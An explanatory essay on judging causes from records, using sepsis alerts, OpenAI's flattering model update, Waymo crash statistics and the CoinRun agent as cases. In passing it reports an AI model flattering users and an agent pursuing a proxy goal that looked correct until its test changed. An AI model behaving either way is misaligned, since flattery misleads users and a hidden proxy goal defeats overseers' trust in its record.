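To learn whether sepsis alerts save lives, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without them, which its records don't show. Patients who trigger an alert are sicker than average, so they may die more often even if the alerts help. The hospital could find out by turning the alerts on in randomly chosen wards, because those wards would otherwise differ from the rest only by chance.

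OpenAI's user trial did compare two versions directly, but they differed in several ways at once. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's explanation for the flattery is therefore a considered guess. Testing it properly would require training a model with every combination of the changes, which means eight models for three changes.

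A randomised experiment is hardly possible with driverless cars, so researchers adjust for the differences they can measure. Waymo corrects for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its cars are also newer than most, but an insurance study that the company cites suggests this matters little. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

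A low crash rate also depends partly on other drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 reports of serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of these look like the other driver's mistake, but a couple may have happened after the Waymo braked for no good reason. The reports come from Waymo and don't always explain why the car acted as it did.

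Even a perfect record can't establish why a system behaves as it does if two different reasons would have produced the same record. This was true of the CoinRun agent until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.
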